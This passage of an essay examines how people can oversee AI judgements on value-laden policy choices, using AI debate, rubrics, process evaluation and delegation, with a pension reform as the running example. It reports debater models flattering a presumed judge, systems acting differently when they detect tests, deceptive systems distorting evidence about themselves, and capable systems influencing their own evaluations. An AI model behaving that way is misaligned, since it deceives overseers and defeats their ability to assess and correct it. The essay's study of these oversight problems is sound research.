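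Debate could also help confirm that an option is the best available. In an example from "AI safety via debate", a traveller asks where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to consider every destination, because an opponent that knows a better one will name it. Similarly, an analyst working alone would have to compare the ministry's 20-clause bill with 1,048,575 other versions. In a debate, the opponent searches those versions and the analyst compares only two.

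The full case for an answer is a tree of points, replies, and replies to replies. A tree with three possible replies at each of ten steps has 59,049 paths, and a debate follows just one. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, that path is good evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game, even without being able to evaluate any of the moves.

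Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. Let H be the judge. When one system makes a proposal x and the judge checks it, the question is whether ∃x H(x), meaning that some proposal exists that she would accept. With an opponent who can make any reply y, it becomes

∃x ∀y H(x, y)

meaning that some proposal exists that she would accept whatever the opponent said. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead a judge who works in polynomial time to the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. That class includes judging a plan under uncertainty and even finding one, so in theory debate gives the judge back everything that uncertainty took away.

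The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a related setting in which the person may get a check wrong, and its guarantees depend on how often that happens. If the analyst has a 5% chance of a mistake at each of 20 steps, independently, she has a 64% chance of making at least one.

### What the last step needs

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Training reinforces whatever wins, so the systems learn honesty if this claim is true and become skilled liars if lying is easier. In the debate about costs, the liar is at a disadvantage because it has to defend a false total with more false claims, until one of them contradicts the accounts.

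Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, build a mathematical model in which a debater can stall by raising an unlikely problem that its opponent needs several turns to explain away. If the judge runs out of patience before the explanation is complete, she goes with her first impression. They give "which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial" as an example of a question where a compelling lie may beat the right answer.

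The debate also has to reach something that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Similarly, on the day of the vote, nobody can check whether employers will hire people of 66 in 2050. The debaters can argue about what happened in other countries, but then the analyst has to weigh evidence rather than check a fact.

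Splitting a forecast into shorter and shorter stretches doesn't solve this problem. It works for a simulation without chance. But when every step involves some luck, a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that are each plausible and together extremely improbable. A ministry could describe thirty years in which employers adapt a little faster and markets do a little better than expected every year. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate a simulation that involves chance.

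Suppose the debaters have settled every fact about who gains and who loses, and disagree only about whether pensioners deserve 50% or 30% of the weight. If no fact determines the weight, neither debater is lying and there is nothing to refute. They can still test the analyst's own view for consistency. If she favours 30%, the debater for pensioners might describe a cut to widows' pensions that she finds appalling but would have to approve. She may then change her weight or decide that widows are a special case, but the debate can't settle which she should do.

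Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question can't be settled and successfully defends that admission. This would be useful for value-laden choices. A debater could claim only that the bill is an improvement if pensioners get more than 40% of the weight, instead of calling it good. That claim is either true or false, so an opponent could attack it in the ordinary way.

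Most of the theory concerns these more tractable questions. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the literature on scalable oversight generally assumes some procedure can certify whether the AI's answer is correct.

### Experiments with an answer key

In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, the debaters and the judge were all programs. Two debaters argued about which digit a hidden image showed, and each revealed a few pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken moral sentiment. They proposed choosing questions that people answer with a bias when unaided, then measuring whether the bias shrinks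 as the debate goes from one step to two or three.

Researchers began with easier cases. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. The debaters were people, mostly from a university debating team, and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is right half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

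Those judges had no reason to care which answer was right. But for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans with strong views on COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, including the claim that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again.

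| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate overall after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was about 15 points for mainstream judges, mainly because consultants talked many of them out of correct answers. It was 4.7 points for sceptical judges, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

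Consultancy did badly because half of the consultants argued for a falsehood. Judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. These figures combine the results that Rahman and colleagues report for each kind of session. At those rates, a consultant that argued for the truth about 70% of the time would serve judges as well as the debate did. So whether an analyst would gain from hearing an opponent depends partly on how often the ministry is right when it defends a bill, and nobody has that figure.

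The experiment is also a weaker test of bias than it seems, because the sceptics started out nearly as accurate as everyone else. Their general views about COVID-19 hardly affected how well they judged these particular claims. The judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident provide a closer test. A third of them switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy, though that difference may also be due to chance. Debate was clearly better than consultancy at keeping judges from abandoning correct answers, but not clearly better at correcting confident mistakes.

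*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger gain for people on questions about scientific discoveries, with human judges' accuracy rising from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

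Opposition may not be the most useful part of debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI systems work together either to reach agreement or to identify the exact point on which they disagreed. Non-expert AI judges then answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates. This approach might suit value questions better, since two careful people may disagree about how much weight to give a consideration rather than about a fact, and neither has to treat the other as a liar. But Jiang and colleagues, too, measured success by whether judges identified the truth.

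### Debates about moral questions

Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate with human judges on moral questions eight years ago, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest substitute, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), uses an AI judge. The researchers began with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question to four AI models several times and in different words, and discarded every question on which a model changed its answer when the wording changed. For the 145 questions left, they treated a model's usual answer as its prior belief.

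The four models then debated each other. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described a judge who would probably disagree with a model, then let the model choose its side. For example, they told a model that put duty ahead of retribution that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would like, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality and was instructed to be objective.

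This is the kind of flattery that training for approval produces elsewhere, and having an opponent didn't prevent it. Two of the models switched more often when they expected an opponent than when they expected to be the only adviser. If both debaters move towards the judge's presumed view, neither will tell her what is wrong with it.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own prior belief. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it tended to rate those against that model's prior belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues take the difference in persuasiveness as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that the higher ratings may have a parallel in human lying, which takes effort and often produces more elaborate stories.

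The judge's prior beliefs could explain both results more simply. In the debates where the two sides spoke at the same time, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same side. If the verdicts had been coin tosses, the more common side would have averaged about 58%. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. AI models learn from much the same text, and the researchers had kept only questions on which all four debaters' beliefs were steady, so the judge probably shared many of those beliefs. A model arguing for its own belief would then often win because the judge already agreed, even if its arguments for the other side were better.

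Carro and colleagues couldn't score accuracy because the questions have no answer key. But they found that when one debater could read and answer the other's statement within the same round, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. Kovařík and Carey recommend this kind of check. If reversing the order of speakers often changes the result, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

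Researchers could test human judges in a similar way. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, far more philosophers chose the riskier of two rescue programmes when they read how many people would die than when they read how many would be saved. An experimenter could repeat this with a debate after each description and see whether the gap shrinks. A much smaller gap would be good evidence that debate makes people's verdicts more consistent, though both groups might still choose the wrong programme.

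Debate may help the judge, since an opponent can point out that saving 200 of 800 people means that 600 die. But the debaters also choose how to describe the facts, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. A debate can establish a fact correctly and still leave the judge with the interpretation one side wanted.

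### When the parts don't add up

Debate narrows a question to one small part, and the judge's verdict on that part has to settle the rest. It does in the debate about costs, because the yearly costs add up to the total. Irving and colleagues say that focusing on a single consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it's unclear whether it gives the right result in general.

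Kovařík and Carey work out a favourable case. If the pieces of evidence are independent, given the right answer, then each one shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

For example, if a piece of evidence is twice as likely when the reform will work as when it will fail, it doubles the odds that the reform will work, whatever else the judge has heard. Each debater then presents its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking does not affect the result.

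A short debate can fail badly when one fact changes how another bears on the choice. For example, a planned cut to disability pensions makes a higher retirement age look unfair, but a hardship fund may reverse that verdict. In the extreme case that Kovařík and Carey analyse, every fact can reverse the effect of all the others, so a judge who lacks a single relevant fact still puts the odds at 50:50. A debate also favours the opponent of a bill that is acceptable only when ten conditions all hold, because the defender has to establish all ten while the opponent can keep quiet about them.

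Both problems become smaller if debaters can make broad claims. The defender can assert all ten conditions at once, and the opponent then has to name one that fails. A debater can also list every relevant fact and let the opponent challenge any item. So interaction between facts doesn't by itself make debate fail, as long as the judge has a rule for drawing a conclusion from the listed facts, but she may have no such rule for values.

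The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of some wholes, which he called organic unities, differs from the sum of the values of their parts. In his view, a beautiful object that nobody sees and mere consciousness each have little value, but the conscious enjoyment of a beautiful object is among the best things there are. He also thought that a wrongdoer's punishment, though painful and so bad in itself, could make the whole situation less bad than if the wrong had gone unpunished. Someone who judged the crime and the punishment separately and added the results would wrongly conclude that the punishment made the situation worse.

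Shelly Kagan made a related point about reasons for action in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988). Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in only one respect, such as whether a person kills someone or lets them die. If one case seems worse, they conclude that this difference matters in every case. Kagan objected that this assumes each factor makes a fixed contribution that is added to the others. A factor might instead multiply or cancel another. Killing is usually worse than letting die, but many people see little difference between killing a murderous attacker in self-defence and leaving him to die in a pit he has fallen into.

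Likewise, the value of the pension bill can differ from the sum of the values of its clauses. Suppose that, compared with present law, raising the retirement age alone is worth +2 and trimming disability pensions alone is worth +1, but doing both is worth −5 because it leaves the injured roofer with nothing to live on. An analyst who judged the two clauses separately and added the results would give the pair +3. Debate has an advantage over working through a fixed list of clauses because twenty clauses make 190 pairs, and an opponent who wants to defeat the bill has a reason to find the harmful pair and show it to her.

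In a sense, values always add up if we describe the parts finely enough. We could treat "leaving a disabled man of 62 without income" as a separate part worth −8, so that the sum comes to −5. But this may not save any work. The analyst can score every version of the bill with 210 numbers if only single clauses and pairs matter, but she needs 1,048,575, one for each version other than present law, if any combination of clauses may have its own effect. Dividing the bill helps her to the extent that most of these numbers are zero.

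Debate may well make it easier for an analyst to judge the effects of a bill's individual clauses. It is less likely to help her judge whether the bill shares its burdens fairly between generations, since that depends on nearly every clause at once. A debater can point out who loses, but the analyst can't find the unfairness in any smaller part of the bill. She has to look at the whole distribution, as she would have without the debate.

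### Parts that remain matters of judgement

Even when a question divides neatly, some of the parts may be hard. Bowkis and colleagues make this objection about research into whether an AI system is safe, which has to combine many findings into one estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing its own objective). One part of the task might be to judge how relevant an experiment on one model is to a different model. Scalable oversight methods assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about the experiment's relevance, and a mistake could invalidate the whole estimate.

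This objection applies directly to policy. If another country raised its retirement age to 67 without much unemployment among older workers, someone has to judge how relevant that is to a country with different employers and weaker unions. If anything, the objection is stronger here, because some of the parts are about values. Judgements about the evidence that an AI system is scheming can be right or wrong, because that question has a true answer even if nobody can find it, but there may be no true answer to how much a roofer's lost year should count.

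Bowkis and colleagues also argue that the answers to the parts are hard to combine when their errors are related. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that an AI system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together. Similarly, ten studies might each, taken alone, double the odds that employers will hire people of 66. If the studies are independent, together they raise the odds from even to 1,024 to one. If they all depend on one survey of employers, they may raise the odds only to two to one, as a single study would.

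According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate has no good solution to this because it breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument. Suppose an argument for the bill has ten steps, all of which have to be true, and the analyst is 95% sure of each. If the steps are independent, she should be 60% sure of the conclusion. If they are related in ways she doesn't understand, the right figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, so she could judge every step perfectly and still not know whether to vote for the bill.

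This worry about AI research applies almost in full to the forecast p in a policy judgement. Bowkis and colleagues note that forecasting has the same difficulty. Economists who share data, training and assumptions will tend to be wrong together, and if AI systems write the studies, copies of one model will share even more. The valuation u mainly has a different problem. When two values can't be added together, a better statistical model of errors won't show how to combine them, because the values aren't two uncertain estimates with related errors.

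Mistakes in policy are also often easier to catch and correct than mistakes in the research that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. They fear that a wrong verdict on an advanced AI system could lead to catastrophe before anyone notices the mistake. A parliament can often try a reform in one region, phase it in over fifteen years or copy a country that went first. If ten studies drew the wrong conclusion about employers from the same misleading survey, people would probably discover the error within a few years of the new retirement age taking effect, while there was still time to amend the law. This advantage doesn't extend to effects that take decades to appear.

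Bowkis and colleagues allow that dividing a question still helps if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, even though some parts may stay difficult. They regard how often this happens in AI safety research as an open question, and it's equally open for policy.

The parts may have to be much easier to judge than the whole. Suppose the analyst would be right about the whole bill 60% of the time, and she divides it into five questions, all of which she has to get right. If her errors are independent, being right 85% of the time on each question gives her only a 44% chance of getting all five right. She needs to be right about 90% of the time on each to do as well as before. Real cases often require less accuracy, because a mistake about widows' pensions may be too small to change the verdict. In a debate she has to judge only one of the parts, but a dishonest debater will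 steer the debate towards the one she judges worst.

Some choices are easier to judge as a whole than in parts. Nearly everyone is certain that it would be wrong to balance a pension fund by confiscating one minority's savings. They are much less certain how much of the wrong comes from the theft, how much from the discrimination and how much from the broken promise, and a clever debater could probably find a flaw in any explanation they gave. A judge who had to defend each part before she could reject the plan might end up less sure that the plan is wrong than when she started.

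Division helps most when different people are good at judging different parts. Demographers can estimate how many pensioners there will be in 2055, employers know whom they would hire, and roofers know what the work is like at 62. If a debate isolates the main disagreement, the people best placed to judge it can do so. But when the disagreement is about how much weight to give pensioners' interests, no group is obviously expert, and the pensioners and workers who know most about what is at stake also have the most to gain from the answer.

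## Judging the procedure or the decision-maker instead

An analyst who can't tell whether the pension bill is good may still be able to tell whether the ministry prepared it well. She can find out whether the ministry consulted actuaries and unions, published its forecasts and answered its critics, without predicting the bill's effects in 2055. People often judge this way. Most patients can't assess a new drug themselves, so they rely on a regulator to demand proper trials before approving it.

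### When a fair procedure makes the result right

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the result and a procedure that is sure to meet it. If two people should get equal shares of a cake, one can cut and the other choose, so that each can get at least half by their own estimate. Imperfect procedural justice has such a standard but no procedure that is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but even a careful court sometimes gets it wrong. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard, and a fair procedure, such as a fair lottery, makes any result fair.

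A judge can stop at the procedure only in the pure case, where following a fair procedure is enough to make the result fair. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney and a doctor tosses a coin, anyone who can check the coin can tell that the result is fair. But somebody first had to judge that the claims were equal. A fair coin toss to decide whether to confiscate a minority's savings wouldn't make the confiscation just.

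On Rawls's view, a fair vote doesn't settle the pension question in the same way, even the part about how much weight pensioners deserve, on which two careful people can disagree without either making a mistake. He held that any workable political procedure can produce unjust laws, so even the best constitution is a case of imperfect procedural justice. Believing that whatever wins the vote is right also doesn't help a member of parliament decide how to vote.

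Cutting and choosing, as when one person cuts a cake and the other picks a slice, looks more promising. A workers' union could draft two pension bills and let a pensioners' association pick one. Each side would only have to know which bill it preferred, which is much easier than knowing which is fair. But the method suits a cake because everyone already agrees on equal shares, and people disagree about what share pensioners should get. It also gives no say to the workers of 2055.

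Most political procedures are imperfect, so how much an analyst can infer from them depends on how often they produce good results. Suppose an expert commission produces good bills 70% of the time, and the analyst judges any bill correctly 60% of the time, independently of the commission. If she judges the commission's bill good, the chance that it is good rises to 78%, because 0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.78. If she judges it bad, the chance is still 61%. She should think the bill more likely good than bad in either case, so reading it would not change her verdict.

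That would save her a lot of work, but someone must already have established the 70% figure by judging many of the commission's bills in some other way. Courts have had some help with this because DNA tests have shown that certain convictions were mistaken, but no laboratory test shows which pension bills were mistakes.

She needs to know less to reject a procedure. If she learns that an insurance company paid the minister to insert clause 9, she has good reason to distrust the clause, even if she doesn't know how often bribed ministers write good laws. But a ministry that took no bribes may still have written a bad bill.

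### Reading the textbook or asking who wrote it

In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely take over research on AI safety, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it or ask who wrote it and how. Most evaluation combines the two, and the process matters more as people become less able to judge the output.

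People usually know something about the process behind a colleague's work, and have good evidence that the colleague is mostly trying to do it well, not just to please them. That evidence is harder to get for an AI system. Carlsmith asks whether a system that does good work where people can check it will also do good work where they can't, which he treats as a problem of generalisation. People can study how the system behaves in many settings and try to read its internal workings. But a system that was deliberately deceiving them could distort the evidence from its behaviour, and perhaps from its workings too.

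Either kind of evaluation is easier in fields like biology, where researchers can run an experiment, or mathematics, where they can check a proof. Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work in areas such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people think, argue and come to a view but never get to see the answer. He considers thinking and arguing a weak check, because people in these areas disagree so widely and for so long. He still believes that thinking provides some evidence, and that ethics and politics have made progress.

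Persistent disagreement may make moral reflection look less successful than it is. People stop debating a moral question once nearly everyone agrees on it, as happened with slavery, so the questions still debated are the ones reflection has not yet settled. This doesn't help the analyst much, though, because the pension bill raises questions that are still open.

Evaluating the process still has some of this weakness. People can check whether the ministry published its forecasts, but they can only think and argue about whether roofers had enough say in the consultation. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental parts of safety research first, then using all the extra research this produces to improve methods for judging the conceptual parts. He acknowledges that testing such methods is harder in philosophy and politics, where ground truth is less accessible and people agree less about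 what good work is.

### Scoring the reasoning and not the verdict

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems' reasoning about moral dilemmas without deciding which answers were right. They collected 1,000 scenarios. In one, someone wonders whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

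The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write criteria for good reasoning about each scenario. Each list has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed it. Each criterion is weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An AI judge then decides which criteria a system's reasoning meets.

Judging becomes much easier this way. A grader can tell whether an answer considers the friend's feelings without having a view on whether to eat the meal. When two experts graded the same answers separately, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

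According to the paper's table, the written reasoning of the 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about harmful advice but only 48% of those about integrating different considerations logically. The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%. Scores had almost no correlation with results on maths, coding or general reasoning tests. Within several families of models, a smaller model beat the largest one, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their steps. If so, the score partly measures how much reasoning a model writes down.

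To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. Where a perfect argument would have scored 1, arguments for one set of conclusions averaged 0.53 and those for the opposite set 0.55, a difference well within chance. A fair test of reasoning should give this result, but it means a judge can't use the score to decide which conclusion to accept. If one of the two conclusions is right in each dilemma, half of these good arguments defend the wrong one.

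In a further 150 scenarios, models have to reason within a given moral theory. They scored about 65% on both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, and 58% on Aristotle's virtue ethics. An analyst could use such a test to check whether the ministry's case for the bill is good utilitarian reasoning, but not to decide whether she should be a utilitarian.

The criteria are also open to dispute. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the criteria made the models look worse than they are. Zhu and Lazar had models write criteria, as the philosophers had done. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria, by weight, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68% to 72%. A model can evidently identify a consideration as important when writing criteria but leave it out of an answer.

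Zhu and Lazar then had one AI model check 11,450 of the philosophers' criteria against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. A second model reviewed its proposed changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. But the new criteria may be so easy to meet that they don't separate good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. And since AI models decided which of the philosophers' criteria were defective, anyone who relies on the new scores has to trust those models' judgement of the criteria. Scoring the reasoning has made each check easier, but people still need to agree on what good reasoning contains.

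### Applying a standard and writing one

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, show that language models can be good at applying a standard and bad at writing one. In their simplest test, a model sees 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judges whether a particular word fits the rule or lists all the words that do. Both tasks are scored by F1, which combines the share of the right words the model finds with the share of its chosen words that are right. A perfect score is 1. The smallest model in one family scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing. The largest, 24 times its size, scored 0.77 and 0.48, so the gap narrowed only from 0.34 to 0.29.

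The gap was wider for computer code. Models scored 0.74 to 0.90 at judging whether a program was correct, but the sets of tests they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. The models tended to add requirements that nobody had stated.

Models did far better when there was a short rule to restate. They scored about 0.99 when asked to turn the rule about words into a small program. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, its gap on this kind of task fell from 0.26 to 0.01. But reasoning did not make it any better at writing tests for code, where the specification consists of prose and examples.

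These experiments involve no moral questions or human authors, so they can only suggest what happens when somebody writes a moral rubric, a list of criteria for a good choice. A rubric for pension bills seems closer to the code than to the double letters, because there is no short rule for fairness between generations that everyone accepts. A utilitarian has a short rule, but applying it to the bill still requires the whole forecast.

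Writing the rubric is in one respect harder than drafting the bill, because the ministry needs only one good bill, while the rubric's author has to say what separates every good bill from every bad one, including those nobody has drafted yet. For the bill with 20 optional clauses, the rubric has to sort 1,048,576 versions. So a judge who writes a moral rubric again faces the producer's difficulty, and perhaps a greater one.

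However, she only has to write it once. Suppose that writing a rubric takes 1,000 hours, applying it takes 2 hours per bill, and judging a bill without it takes 50. The rubric saves time overall from the 21st bill onward. A country may not see 21 major pension reforms in a century, but an AI developer who scores millions of answers would recover the effort almost immediately. This is a good reason to use rubrics for training AI systems, if the rubrics are right.

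Mistakes in a rubric can be hard to find, especially omissions. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked models to review them. The models spotted wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones, or closer to three times as often after adjusting for false alarms. A reader can object to a criterion that shouldn't be there, but to notice a missing one they have to think of it themselves. A ministry that drafts its bill to satisfy the rubric has a strong incentive to exploit these omissions.

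Comparing lists written separately can reveal some omissions. Zhu and Lazar compared models' lists with philosophers' lists for 100 dilemmas, chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to have the most to add. On average, a model's list lacked 2.3 of the philosophers' points, while the philosophers' list lacked 5.2 of the model's. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, and Zhu and Lazar allow that some of these may not count as moral considerations.

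Two lists also allow a rough estimate of how many considerations both analysts missed. Suppose one analyst lists 20 considerations and another lists 25, with 15 in common. If each was equally likely to think of any consideration and they worked independently, there are about 20 × 25 / 15 ≈ 33 considerations. Together they have found 30, so about three are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. But if both analysts read the same books, they will have overlooked the same things, and the estimate will be too low.

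Chen and colleagues found that one remedy works for code: discarding any set of tests that rejects a program known to be correct. Among the remaining sets, wrong rejections fell from between 58% and 92% to at most about 5%, but only 5% to 39% of the sets passed. A moral version might discard any rubric that rejects vaccinating children against smallpox or approves the plan to confiscate a minority's savings, but the remaining rubrics could still give different verdicts on raising the retirement age.

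### Trusting the decision-maker

Even a careful rubric will leave some cases open. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that officials need discretion for this reason. If a law lets people with a "serious physical impairment" retire early, an official has to decide whether a roofer with a bad back qualifies. The analyst might therefore do better to judge the official than the rules.

According to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, scientists rely on other people for many results that they can't check themselves, and this works because researchers can hold each other responsible. She doubts that people can trust an AI system in the same sense, since nobody can hold it responsible.

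Some people reply that trust doesn't require a responsible moral agent. They think supervisors should stop trying to verify an AI judge's values and instead ask when it is safe to delegate to the judge. They consider this safe if the system has enough discretion to handle cases its rules leave open, treats unusual cases predictably, and is corrigible, meaning that people can find its mistakes and it lets people correct them.

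Predictability is the easiest of these to test, for example by giving the system the same case in different words. But a judge can be predictably wrong. Some AI systems also behave differently when they detect a test, so the results may not predict what they do later.

Corrigibility offers more protection, because mistakes matter less if people can reverse them. But someone has to recognise a mistake before they can correct it. If the system stops a pension because it confused two people with the same name, the pensioner will soon complain. But if it has slightly favoured the old over the young in thousands of decisions, a supervisor can only find out by judging how much the young deserved, and she had hoped to delegate that judgement to the system.

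Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would go much further and eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, because they could become wiser, more virtuous and quicker than people. Under this proposal, there should first be strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, and they should be coherent, highly intelligent, good at philosophy and willing to revise their values for good reasons. They should also have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company. Before the final handover, people would spend a period making important decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

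These tests would help people reject an unsuitable system, such as one that contradicts itself from day to day, but passing them would be weaker grounds for certifying a system. A company's profits are easy to count, so a good record in business would mainly show that the system can forecast and plan.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. But Bentham's Bulldog expects that people might not believe the right answers to moral questions if they heard them, and philosophers grading a system could make the same mistake.

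### Who judges the track record

A system that makes good decisions may still have no right to make them. The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better than other people is enough to give someone authority over them. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in what they can understand. On Rawls's view, for example, governments owe citizens reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can't assess the reasons of an AI system whose thinking they can't understand, even if it discloses them all.

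Rost thinks the most promising way around this comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. In Raz's account, an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. People don't have to understand how a doctor reached a diagnosis, as long as they can tell that patients who follow the doctor's advice do better.

Central banks show that this can work when experts know more than their overseers, but not vastly more. Parliament can see whether inflation is near the target, question the governor in public and appoint someone else. If each check independently misses 20% of serious failures, all three miss only 0.8% of them. Rost argues that with a far more capable AI system the checks would fail together, because each depends on parliament's ability to evaluate the system's performance. In the worst case, all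 three would miss 20% of serious failures, the same as a single check.

People also have to judge a track record. To credit a system with a good result, they need to know what would have happened without it, which is hard even for an ordinary reform. Rost adds that a highly capable system could anticipate and influence the measures people intend to use to assess it.

People also have to decide whether those measures capture what matters. Suppose an AI system runs the pension scheme for ten years, and poverty among pensioners falls from 12% to 8%. The figure doesn't measure whether people of 66 have time to look after their grandchildren, and someone has to notice this and decide how much it counts. Rost describes a regress in which legitimacy requires independent evaluation, evaluation requires adequate measures, and assessing the measures requires the abilities that people lack and the system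 has.

This probably overstates the problem for the values themselves. Rost assumes that a superintelligent system would understand better than anyone how the measures relate to what people value. But a pensioner who can't afford heating knows that something is wrong, whatever the poverty figure is. On a response-dependent standard, the system can't overrule people's verdict, just as Aristotle's cook can't overrule the guest. The regress is much harder to escape for effects that nobody experiences directly, such as a slightly higher risk that the fund collapses in 2070.

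Rost suggests limiting such a system's authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes. The system might then manage the pension fund's investments, because people can compare the returns with those of similar funds. People would still have to decide themselves how much workers owe pensioners.
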